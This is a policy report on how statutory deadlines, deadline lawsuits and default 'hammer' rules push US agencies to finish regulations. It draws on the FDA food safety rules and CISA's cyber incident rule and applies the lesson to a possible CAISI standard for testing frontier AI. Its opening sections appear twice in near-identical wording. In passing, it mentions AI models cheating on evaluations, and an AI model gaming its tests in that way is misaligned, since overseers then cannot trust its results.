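# Statutory deadlines and default rules as a way to get AI safety standards written

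## How a law can make an agency write a rule

In the United States, Congress passes laws and government agencies write most of the detailed rules. A car safety law might order the transport department to set a braking standard, leaving the department's engineers to work out the stopping distance. A statutory deadline is the date in the law by which the agency must finish its rule. Agencies miss most of these deadlines, so Congress has sometimes added a default rule, or hammer, which is written into the law and takes effect if the agency is late. Bills now before Congress would take the same approach to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models. No federal agency has yet issued a binding standard for testing these models.

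### Why Congress leaves the detail to agencies

Members of Congress rarely know technical details such as how hot a storage drum may safely get, and they have little time to find out. An agency has specialists, can collect data from firms and the public, and can amend a rule without waiting for a new law. *Agency Delay*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report for Congress, gives complexity and agency expertise as a principal reason for delegating. Delegation also lets legislators put off an argument they cannot settle, as Lipton points out in *Statutory Hammers*, a 2026 law review essay in favour of default rules.

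Usually Congress leaves the timing open as well. In one count that the Congressional Research Service cites, only about 8 percent of agency rulemakings had a statutory deadline. Without a deadline, an agency with a duty to act must do so within a "reasonable time". Judges often lose patience after two or three years, or sooner if people's health is at stake, but in 1984 a federal appeals court allowed a five-year delay by the Federal Communications Commission.

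### From statute to final rule

The usual procedure is notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the Administrative Procedure Act sets out for most federal agencies. Staff study the problem and draft a proposed rule. This stage has no fixed length and can easily be the longest. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs then reviews the draft. A 1993 executive order allows 90 days for this review, with extensions. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments from anyone, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The Environmental Protection Agency once received more than 50,000 comments on whether to regulate greenhouse gases. Staff have to read the comments, answer the important ones in writing and change the text where a commenter has a point. After a second White House review, the agency publishes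 the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for rules with large economic effects.

This process takes one to two years on average, and many statutory deadlines fall in the same range. If each of the two White House reviews takes 90 days and the comment period lasts 60, they use up 240 days of a one-year deadline. That leaves the agency about four months to design the rule and answer the comments.

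The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip public comment for "good cause", and agencies short of time sometimes do so. A deadline alone is not enough, but courts have accepted very tight deadlines in complicated statutes as good cause.

Lawsuits then follow, and they can last for years. Firms that find the rule too strict can sue, as can campaigners who find it too weak, and a court may cancel the rule (vacatur). In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a vague instruction from Congress now protects a rule less than it did. Lipton adds that trade associations raise vague objections at the comment stage so they can use them later in court. The essay is a work of advocacy, with a subtitle that refers to "cynical litigation", but it describes a real incentive for agencies that expect lawsuits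 to write slowly and defensively.

### What a standard for testing AI would contain

For AI, the rule would be an evaluation standard, meaning a rule or official method that fixes how developers or testers must check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and what result is acceptable. A standard for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, would have to specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, who runs the test, at what point before release, and whether testers first switch off the model's refusals. Testers often measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than similar people do without it, so the standard would need a comparison group. It would also need statistics and a way to catch models that cheat on the test, a problem the federal testing centre has written about. Finally, it would have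 to set the amount of uplift above which the developer must act.

Scientists can settle much of the method among themselves. I expect the main dispute to be over the number, because it is a judgment about how much risk the public should bear.

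## How a law can make an agency write a rule

In the United States, Congress passes laws and government agencies fill in most of the detail. For instance, a car safety law might require the transport department to set a braking standard, and the department's engineers would then work out the stopping distance. A statutory deadline is a date in the law by which the agency must finish that work. Agencies miss these deadlines more often than they meet them, so Congress has sometimes added a default rule, also called a hammer, which is written into the law and takes effect if the agency is late. Bills now before Congress would apply the same approach to frontier AI, the most capable AI models. No federal agency has yet issued a binding standard for testing these models.

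### Why Congress leaves the detail to agencies

Members of Congress rarely know technical details such as how hot a storage drum may safely get, and they have little time to find out. An agency has specialists, can collect data from firms and the public, and can amend a rule without waiting for a new law. *Agency Delay*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, gives complexity and agency expertise as a principal reason for delegating. Legislators also delegate to put off arguments they cannot settle, as Lipton points out in *Statutory Hammers*, a 2026 law review essay in favour of default rules.

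Congress usually leaves the timing open as well. In one count cited by the Congressional Research Service, about 8 percent of agency rulemakings had a statutory deadline. Without a deadline, an agency with a duty to act must do so within a "reasonable time", which judges interpret generously. They often find a delay unreasonable after two or three years, or sooner if people's health is at stake, but in 1984 a federal appeals court allowed a five-year delay by the Federal Communications Commission.

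### From statute to final rule

Most federal agencies normally make rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act. Staff study the problem and draft a proposed rule. This stage has no fixed length and can easily be the longest. If the rule is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs then reviews the draft, for which a 1993 executive order allows 90 days, with extensions. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The Environmental Protection Agency once received more than 50,000 comments on whether to regulate greenhouse gases. Staff have to read the comments, answer the important ones in writing and change the text where a comment justifies it. After a second White House review, the agency publishes the final rule,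 which normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for rules with large economic effects.

These steps take one to two years on average, and many statutory deadlines fall in the same range. If both White House reviews take 90 days and the comment period lasts 60, an agency with a one-year deadline has about four months left to design the rule and answer the comments.

Agencies short of time sometimes skip the comment stage, which the act permits for "good cause". A deadline alone does not count as good cause, but courts have found good cause where a complicated statute set a very tight deadline.

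Lawsuits follow, and they can last for years. Firms that find the rule too strict can sue, as can campaigners who find it too weak, and a court may vacate (cancel) the rule. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a vague instruction from Congress now protects a rule less than it did. Lipton adds that trade associations use the comment stage to plant vague objections for later use in court. Lipton writes as an advocate, but officials who expect a lawsuit do have good reason to write slowly and defensively.

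### What a standard for testing AI would contain

For AI, the rule would be an evaluation standard, which is a rule or official method that sets how testers must check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and what result is acceptable. A standard for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would have to specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, who runs the test, how long before release it is run, and whether testers first switch off the model's refusals. Testers often measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than similar people do without it, so the standard would need a comparison group. It would also need agreed statistics and a way to catch models that cheat on the test. Finally, it would have to set the amount of uplift above which the developer must act.

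Scientists can settle much of the method among themselves, but the number is a judgment about how much risk the public should bear, and firms have far more reason to fight over it.

Federal officials have so far produced parts of such a standard. On 24 November 2026 the government's AI testing centre published a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and gave the public 90 days to comment. The guide covers methods, and no developer has to follow it. An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a cut-off. In it, President Trump told the National Security Agency to run a classified test of models' hacking abilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such a model may then volunteer to show it to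 the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this arrangement authorises mandatory licensing.

A classified threshold is hard for outsiders to criticise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

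### CAISI, the likeliest author

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the obvious body to write an evaluation standard. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a Trump order that agencies call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's scramble to comply with the order. A House bill would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI.

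CAISI, a centre at NIST, has no power to make binding rules. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as developing guidelines, helping industry with voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI firms has a legal duty to listen to the centre. If Congress set CAISI a deadline and changed nothing else, the most it could get would be non-binding advice delivered on time.

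### Why agencies are late

Lack of money is the most obvious cause, as CAISI shows. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026. Transformer and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, estimate that its British counterpart has roughly six to eight times as much. When the House science committee approved the bill to put CAISI into law, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the proposed $20 million a year insufficient and suggested $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre needs, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

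A deadline for one rule can also delay another. In the 1990s, when a union sued over a rule on workers' exposure to cadmium that was almost six years late, the workplace safety agency answered that Congress had set it deadlines for other rules. The Interior Department once blamed a missed deadline on a 13-month spending ban that Congress itself had imposed.

Politics can stop an agency's work even when its staff are able to do it. The administration removed CAISI's new director within days in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and by early November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It has since resumed publishing, with the November draft. The White House also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move might give the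 centre more influence, but it would also put its findings closer to people with a stake in them.

Sometimes the science is hard. An agency may not know how to measure what Congress wants it to limit, and a test for AI models can go out of date while the agency is still collecting public comments. An agency with a deadline still has to work out what it doesn't know. The Congressional Research Service finds that, other things being equal, agencies with a statutory deadline finish only a few months sooner than agencies without one.

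### Four designs

Suppose Congress wants a fire-safety rule for home battery packs and gives a Battery Office until 1 January 2028 to write it.

**A bare deadline.** If the office misses a deadline that no one can enforce in court, the same packs stay on sale. The people whose houses may burn bear the loss, and few of them have ever heard of the deadline. Congress can still hold hearings or threaten to cut the office's budget. Deadlines in US statutes are seldom this bare, because anyone the delay harms can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A deadline is bare if Congress has barred such suits, if no one can show an injury, or if it comes from an executive order, since presidents routinely add a clause denying anyone the right to enforce the order.

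**A deadline with a right to sue.** Congress adds that any resident may bring a deadline suit, a lawsuit asking a court to order the office to do its duty. A firefighters' union sues in March 2028, and a judge sets a new date at the end of 2029 but cannot dictate what goes into the rule. Federal appeals courts in the West hold that they must order an agency to act once it has missed a statutory date, but the appeals court in Washington, D.C., still weighs the agency's other work before deciding whether to order action. It once refused to order a decision on a drug maker's overdue application, because every other application was overdue too and the order would only have moved that firm to the front of the queue. The law's wording also matters, because "shall issue" creates a duty while "may issue" does not, and a duty to "review" does not oblige an agency to finish reviewing.

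**A default rule that binds industry.** Here the law itself bans the sale of home battery packs from 1 January 2028 unless the office's rule is in force. This is a hard hammer, a default so strict that nobody affected wants it to take effect, so battery makers will send the office data and press it to finish. Congress used this design in a 1984 law on hazardous waste. A soft hammer is a milder default. For example, packs could stay on sale after the date, but only for installation outdoors, three metres from any wall. Makers who can live with that have less reason to help the office and may prefer that it never finishes. But Congress is more likely to let a soft hammer take effect, whereas it may grant a last-minute extension to avoid a ban that would shut down an industry.

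Lipton argues that a hammer, a harsh default that applies if the agency doesn't write its own rule, also changes firms' incentives to sue. Without a hammer, a firm that gets a rule cancelled goes back to having no rule, so it risks little by suing. With one, cancellation may bring back the default, so firms have to ask whether the agency's rule is worse. Whether the default returns depends on the law's wording. A default that applies "until a valid rule is in force" should return if a court cancels the agency's rule, but one that applies only "if the office issues no rule by 1 January" may be gone for good once the office has issued any rule, even a flawed one. Agencies facing hammers have also tended to neglect other duties and rush their own deliberation, especially if Congress gave them no extra money.

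Congress can also penalize the agency itself. It once withheld part of certain offices' budgets until a final rule came out. This kind of penalty gives officials, but not the industry, a reason to want the rule finished.

**Approval by default.** Makers must apply to the office before selling a new pack, but they may sell it if the office has not decided within 180 days. Delay therefore helps the maker and exposes buyers to packs the office has not approved. An office with too few inspectors will let applications through unread, or reject them in bulk to be safe.

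### How to judge a case

Real laws can be classified more finely than these types allow by asking four questions. The first is what event starts the duty. If battery makers must comply "two years after the office publishes a test method", the office can postpone the duty indefinitely by not publishing one, unless Congress adds a backstop date, which is the latest date the duty can start whatever the office has done. The second is what happens if the date is missed, and who is hurt by it. The third is how detailed the default is. Firms can obey a three-metre rule on the day it takes effect, but they would have to guess what "adequate fire protection" requires. The fourth is whether only Congress can move the date, or whether the agency, a court or the president can too.

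To compare results, this report counts a rule as on time if the agency issues the final text within three months of the statutory date. A rule survives if nobody sues or if the courts leave its main requirements standing. It changes conduct if it requires firms to start or stop doing something.

| Verdict | On time? | Survived in court? | Changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
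| Rushed | Yes | No, or the agency soon had to withdraw or rewrite it | Briefly or in part |
| Hollow | Yes or no | Yes | No |
| Late | No | Yes, or not yet tested | Only after the delay, if at all |

A battery rule that capped surface heat at a temperature no pack on the market reaches would not change manufacturers' conduct, even if the agency issued it early and won every lawsuit. If the agency never acts and the default rule takes effect, that rule also has to survive legal challenges and change conduct.

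## Deadlines enforced only by lawsuit: the food safety rules

When Congress sets a deadline without a default rule, somebody has to sue to enforce it. In the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, for example, Congress ordered one agency to write rules in seven areas, most of them within 18 months, and the agency missed every deadline. Two campaign groups sued and won, but the last rule still came out almost four years late.

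### What Congress ordered

President Obama signed the Food Safety Modernization Act on 4 January 2011. Congress wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates nearly all food sold in the United States except meat, poultry and eggs, to prevent contamination as well as respond to outbreaks. The act required rules in seven areas, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed in *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg* (2013). Food factories would have to identify and control hazards, and importers would have to check their foreign suppliers. Other rules would cover how farms grow and harvest fruit and vegetables, how trucks and trains carry food, how companies guard against deliberate contamination, and how private auditors stay independent of the businesses they audit. The FDA also had to clarify which activities turn a farm into a food "facility",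 which it did in the factory rule.

| Rule | Due under the act | Date agreed in 2014 | Published | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard controls in factories (separate rules for human and animal food) | 4 July 2012 | 30 August 2015 | 17 September 2015 | 38 |
| Checks on foreign suppliers | 4 January 2012 | 31 October 2015 | 27 November 2015 | 47 |
| Independence of auditors | 4 July 2012 | 31 October 2015 | 27 November 2015 | 41 |
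| Growing and harvesting produce | Draft by 4 January 2012, final rule a year after comments closed | 31 October 2015 | 27 November 2015 | No fixed final date |
| Clean transport | 4 July 2012 | 31 March 2016 | 6 April 2016 | 45 |
| Deliberate contamination | 4 July 2012 | 31 May 2016 | 27 May 2016 | 47 |

### Why the FDA was late

The FDA does not seem to have delayed on purpose. It set up a committee, which created six teams, and those teams formed working groups. Every rule needed subject experts, lawyers, economists and writers, and the agency had too few of them to write so many large rules at once. Managers chose to write four rules first because those four offered the most benefit to public health and the other rules depended on them. They left the rules on transport, auditors and deliberate contamination for later.

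The four drafts then went to the White House budget office for review in November and December 2011. The first two came out more than a year later, far beyond the usual 90 days and only after the lawsuit had begun. The campaigners had also sued the acting budget director, but in January 2013 the parties agreed to drop those claims, so any court order would bind the FDA but not the office holding its drafts.

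Money was also short. A critic named England told FoodNavigator that Congress sets deadlines "and then does not give them the money to do it" (*FDA agrees to new deadlines on FSMA final rules*, 2014).

### How a deadline suit works

The Center for Food Safety and the Center for Environmental Health sued on 29 August 2012, eight weeks after the July deadline. The FDA admitted that it was late but argued that the court should instead consider whether it had taken unreasonably long, given the difficulty of the work.

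The argument relies on section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The plaintiff must first show an injury of its own. Sylvester notes in *Compelling Compliance* (2024), a law review article on missed deadlines, that the Supreme Court rejects suits by people whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law. In practice, Congress can't sue over the deadlines it sets either.

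Standing to sue could be harder to establish for AI than for food. A consumer group can point to members who eat lettuce. A group worried that a model might help someone build a biological weapon fears an event that may never happen and would harm everyone alike. AI developers could more easily show a financial injury from regulatory uncertainty, but some may prefer to have no standard.

Next, the plaintiff must identify a specific act that the law requires. The leading case is *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), in which environmentalists complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage wild land it had a duty to preserve. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Scalia wrote that courts can compel only a "discrete" action that the law demands, and gave issuing a rule by a statutory deadline as an example. If an agency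 has a general goal and discretion over how to reach it, nobody can sue under section 706(1) to make it try harder. A law telling CAISI to "promote reliable testing of AI models" would be close to unenforceable, whereas "publish a test method for biological uplift by 1 January 2028" would give a plaintiff a specific act to ask a court to order.

If Congress set no date, the judge has to decide whether the delay is unreasonable. Most courts use six considerations from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, the 1984 case in which the Federal Communications Commission got away with a five-year delay. Lawyers call them the TRAC factors:

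1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable from Congress can show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when health is at stake than when only money is.
4. The judge should consider what faster action here would do to the agency's more urgent work.
5. The judge should also consider whom the delay harms, and how badly.
6. A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith.

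A judge can reach almost any answer using this list. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* (2013) describes one court that accepted a ten-year wait for a decision on permanent residence, and another that found three years too long for a rule protecting workers from ethylene oxide, a toxic gas.

Courts disagree about whether the TRAC factors apply when Congress has set a date. In the late 1990s the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* that they do not. It reasoned that an agency that misses a statutory date has "unlawfully withheld" its action, and that under the act courts "shall" compel such action, which leaves them no choice. The court ordered the Interior Department to finish designating an endangered species' habitat regardless of its other work. The Ninth Circuit took the same view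 in 2002, as did the Fourth Circuit in 2018, when it upheld an order that the Energy Department remove at least a ton of plutonium from South Carolina within two years (cited in Mastrodimos 2023).

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., treats a missed deadline as one of the six factors, and the Eighth Circuit has followed it. The generic drug maker in section 1 lost in the Washington court even though the law gave the FDA 180 days and the agency expected to take between 389 and 669. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, which matters because many statutes send challenges to the Washington court, often exclusively.

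The two groups of courts differ less on late rules than they appear to. The drug maker lost because a court order would have moved it ahead of other applicants, and a safety rule for a whole industry has no such queue. The Washington court applied the six factors and ordered prompt action after the Coast Guard had taken nine years over oil tanker rules that Congress wanted within one. The main difference is probably how long a plaintiff has to wait. A group that sued eight weeks after the deadline, as the food campaigners did, would have had a much weaker case in the Washington court.

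### What the judge ordered

Judge Phyllis Hamilton sat in northern California, so the Ninth Circuit's stricter rule applied. In April 2013 she declared that the FDA had broken the law and refused to weigh its excuses. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, she still had to ask whether an injunction would serve the purpose of the food safety act. The FDA argued that hurried rules would protect nobody. She agreed that badly considered rules would not make food safer, but thought Congress had set dates because it wanted the process to end. She told the two sides to negotiate a timetable, since any date she picked herself would "necessarily be arbitrary".

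The FDA and the campaigners failed to agree on dates. According to Food Safety Magazine, the FDA offered "target timeframes" running from 2015 through 2016. *Court Rejects FDA's "Target Timeframes" for FSMA Regulations* (Carvajal, 2013) reports that in June Hamilton found these too loose to enforce and the campaigners' dates too strict for such complicated work. She ordered the remaining drafts by 30 November 2013 and all the final rules by 30 June 2015. The Center for Food Safety called the order a "critical victory". Hamilton refused the FDA's request for more time.

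The FDA appealed, and in February 2014 the parties settled. According to Food Safety News' *FSMA gets new deadlines for final rules*, the agency dropped its appeal and the campaigners accepted the staggered dates in the table above. The agency could still ask the court for extensions if it showed good cause.

The settlement dates were two to eleven months later than the judge's, and all fell within the period that the FDA had proposed and she had rejected. The lawsuit may therefore have gained very little time over the FDA's own plan, but it made the plan an obligation. After missing every date in the act, the FDA published each rule within a month of its settlement date. The notes in Open Casebook's *Center for Food Safety v. Hamburg*, a teaching text for law students, call such remedies better than nothing but hardly sufficient, since the agency has already missed one deadline and the court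 can only give it another.

The extra years didn't produce trouble-free rules either. In August 2016, a month before large food factories had to start complying, the FDA (2016) postponed parts of four of the rules. The postponements lasted up to two years and followed strong objections from industry, according to Faegre Drinker's *New FSMA Compliance Deadlines Impact Written Customer Assurances* (2016). Most were narrow, though, and Covington's *FDA Extends Compliance Dates for Certain Provisions of FSMA Rules* (2016) notes that the main dates for large companies didn't change. The food rules count as late by the test in section 1. They changed what firms had to do, but only after years in which the old rules stayed in place.

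A delay of that length would do more harm to an AI evaluation standard than to a food transport rule. The basics of carrying food in a clean truck changed little between 2012 and 2016, but a test designed for one year's AI models may be of little use for evaluating models released four years later.

### What a judge cannot order

A judge may set a deadline or accept one the agency proposes, require progress reports, and keep the case open until the agency finishes the rule. *Norton* confirmed that the agency still decides what the rule contains. A plaintiff can therefore win a deadline suit, get a weak rule, and need a second lawsuit to challenge its substance.

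An agency that ignores the order risks a finding of contempt, but judges almost never go further than that. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites research that found only four instances of judges briefly jailing federal officials. Judges can also allow more time if an agency acting in good faith could not have met the date, or if meeting it would endanger other essential programmes.

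A rule issued after its statutory deadline is generally still valid. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), coal companies argued that the Social Security commissioner had lost the power to assign retired miners to them for benefits, because the law required the commissioner to finish by 1 October 1993 and about 10,000 assignments came later. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency that misses a deadline keeps its power to act unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. Under the opposite rule, an agency could escape a job it didn't want by missing the deadline.

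Firms usually keep whatever they saved during the delay, because agencies normally need Congress's express permission to make a rule retroactive. *Going Back in Time* (Schmitter 2013) examines an exception, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed a 2008 deadline for new renewable fuel rules. The EPA put the rules into effect in July 2010 and applied them to all of that year, which raised refiners' obligations for January to June after the fact. Refiners sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the agency. If more courts did this, industries would have less to gain from delay, but firms would also have to guess at rules that did not yet exist. Retroactive rules seem unworkable for AI testing, since a developer cannot run a pre-release test after the release.

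### How often agencies meet their dates

The food rules were later than most, but agencies commonly miss statutory deadlines. The broadest count is Atherley's (2015) *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank. Atherley used the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules in progress, to collect more than 4,320 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014. The entries for 2,684 of them were good enough to show whether the agency had been on time, and agencies met 47.4 percent of those. This figure is generous because a temporary rule with the force of law counted as meeting the deadline.

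Agencies also faced just under 600 court-set deadlines in the same period and met nearly 80 percent of them. Atherley concludes that more involvement by judges could help. It probably would, but the gap between the rates for court and statutory deadlines exaggerates the effect. More than 500 of the court deadlines fell on the EPA and the Interior Department, which are also better than average at meeting Congress's dates. The EPA met 64.5 percent of its statutory deadlines and almost 90 percent of its court deadlines, a gap of about 25 points, compared with 32 for the government as a whole. Fear of judges explains only part of the remaining gap, because courts set their dates years after Congress does, when the agency may have done much of the work. Courts also often ask the agency what it can manage before setting a date, and the FDA had helped to choose the dates it met.

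Whether agencies meet their deadlines depends on more than how many are due. Agencies had 188 deadlines in 2000 and met over 70 percent of them. In 2011 they had 180 and met fewer than 35 percent. Many of the 2011 deadlines came from the new health insurance and banking laws, which required agencies to build complicated systems from scratch. Writing a first standard for evaluating AI models would be more like the work due in 2011.

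Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, also used the Unified Agenda, and estimated that a deadline saves about 100 days on average. When agencies finished a rule with a deadline, they were still an average of 386 days late, or 508 days for significant rules. Gersen and O'Connell also found that deadlines are associated with interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented, so some of the time saved may come from reduced public scrutiny.

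Other counts vary with the law and the method. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act, or 76 percent, a far worse record than in Atherley's data. Figures from this decade are scarce. Wu cites a House committee's tally of the more than 400 rules required by the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law. As of May 2023 it showed 224 written, not all of them final. This is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how many rules missed their deadlines and the committee may have stopped updating the page. But one required rule, on executive pay at financial firms, is certainly still unfinished.

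Politics may explain part of the pattern. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws passed between 1995 and 2014, found that Congress is more likely to impose rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. These lawmakers want the rules finished before they lose power. If the work runs late, it can pass to a president who never wanted the rule, and a deadline suit may then be the only remaining pressure on the agency to finish.

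### Stricter courts, rewards or hammers

Sylvester wants all courts to follow the western approach and order action whenever an agency misses a statutory date. Sylvester thinks the TRAC factors let judges replace Congress's priorities with their own, and tries to appeal to both sides of the quarrel over regulation. People who distrust agencies should like strict enforcement because a date is one of the few controls that a Congress of generalists has over technical work, and people who favour regulation should like it because a rule that is never issued protects nobody.

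This is a convincing reading of the statute but a less convincing cure for delay, because Hamilton applied nearly the approach that Sylvester recommends and the food rules still came three to four years late. A court order doesn't give an agency more staff. Sylvester describes a case in which plaintiffs sought nine overdue rules from the EPA a year after the same court had ordered it to produce more than 30 others, and the staff who could have written the nine were busy with the others. Strict enforcement can even encourage agencies to keep their budgets small. Wu reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service, which faces constant suits over endangered species, asked Congress to cap its funding for that work so that it could plead lack of money in court.

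Sylvester accepts that hammers have the advantage of taking effect without a lawsuit, but still prefers the courts. A default that Congress writes itself may be a bad rule, and the country could be stuck with it. An agency rushing to finish before the hammer takes effect may also write a poor rule. Finally, Congress would have to agree on the details of the default, and it often can't.

Supporters such as Lipton reply that a harsh default needn't be good policy, as long as firms want to avoid it. The food case supports them. No food company lost anything when the FDA missed its July 2012 deadline, and the delay postponed the companies' cost of complying. Had the act stopped imports from unchecked suppliers on that date, importers would have had a strong reason to press the White House to release the draft. Agencies do hurry when a harsh default is about to take effect, as the EPA did over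 toxic air pollution.

But Sylvester's objection about drafting also has force. A ban on unchecked imports might have emptied supermarket shelves, and everyone would have expected Congress to postpone it. A milder default, such as requiring every factory to keep a written hazard plan, would have been easy to draft and safe to let take effect. It is hard to think of any default that legislators could have written for deliberate contamination, because the FDA itself wanted more information before it proposed a rule. So a hammer suits some duties much better than others, and Congress could have used one for factories while leaving deliberate contamination to the courts.

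Wu thinks that both camps rely too heavily on punishment. An agency with a short deadline and too few staff can take people off other work, miss the date and risk a lawsuit, or publish a thinly argued rule and risk having a court vacate it. Wu searched federal appeals decisions and found 103 that mentioned both a statutory deadline and the usual test of whether a rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Only two suggested that judges might go easier on an agency that had hurried to meet its date. Skipping public comment is of limited help too, because courts have accepted deadlines of 49 and 60 days as tight enough to justify it, but not 12, 14 or 18 months.

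Wu proposes rewarding agencies that meet their deadlines with lighter court review. If a rule is issued on time, Congress would either bar judges from striking it down as poorly reasoned or let them check only whether the agency considered certain listed factors. A late agency would face normal review and the usual deadline suits. Wu recommends this for cases where speed matters more than polish and the agency is willing but overstretched, and warns that it may never suit an agency in serious conflict with Congress.

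The FDA of 2011 would have been a reasonable candidate for Wu's reward, lighter review in court, because it was willing to write the rules but short of specialists. Lighter review gives officials a reason to stop polishing their drafts, although it would not have moved the FDA's drafts through the White House any faster. Hammers address a different problem by giving industry a reason to stop obstructing.

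Trying the reward on an AI evaluation standard would be riskier. CAISI is small and overstretched, which fits Wu's conditions, but Congress cannot know whether the administration in office on the due date will want a strong standard. An administration that didn't could publish an empty one on time and be safe from challenge. Wu's narrower version would reduce that danger if Congress listed what the standard must contain, such as a comparison group, rules on how many attempts a tester gets, and a threshold above which the developer must act. Judges could then strike down a standard that omitted any of these, but not one that set the threshold too high to matter.

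## Missed dates with no consequence: cyber incident reports and the AI executive orders

When the FDA missed its deadlines for the food safety rules, campaigners took it to court. Other deadlines, including those in presidential orders, have no such court enforcement. In 2022 Congress ordered a rule on reporting cyberattacks, and the rule is still unfinished. Presidents Biden and Trump set much shorter deadlines for work on testing AI models. Officials say they met those deadlines, but almost nothing they produced is binding on developers.

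### A duty that waits for its rule

Until 2022 most private companies could choose whether to tell the federal government that hackers had broken in. Congress decided to end that choice for important industries after major attacks on the software supplier SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the east coast. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on 15 March 2022. The act will require companies in 16 sectors, such as energy, water and health care, to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is a different body from CAISI, the AI testing centre.

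Congress required CISA to publish a proposed rule by 15 March 2024 and a final rule within 18 months of the proposal, according to the law firm Wiley in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the proposal on 4 April 2024, 20 days late, which made the final rule due on 4 October 2025.

The final rule's deadline depended on when CISA published the proposal, so CISA's small delay also moved that deadline back about three weeks. If CISA had held back the proposal until January 2027, the final rule would not have been due until the middle of 2028. Congress could have prevented this by also setting a fixed latest date for the final rule.

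CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and then its own later target dates. In August 2025, seven weeks before the deadline, the government's regulatory agenda scheduled the final rule for May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). CISA then planned public meetings for March 2026 to hear from industry again. It cancelled them because Congress let the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapse, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) warned that the rule would probably be delayed further. CISA held the meetings in June and set a new target of September, as Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports. It sent the final rule to the White House budget office on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final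 rule is at the White House* (2026). On 10 November the rule was still awaiting review, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. If the reviewers take the usual 90 days, they will finish on 30 December, almost 15 months after the statutory date.

Some of the delay has legitimate causes that are common when an agency writes a large rule. CISA's proposal would have covered more than 300,000 organisations, many of which already had to report to other agencies. Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* reports that a federal council had counted 52 existing or proposed reporting requirements, and that companies warned overlapping demands could confuse staff during an attack. CISA also had hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026, which it was reportedly about to fill (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on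 the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

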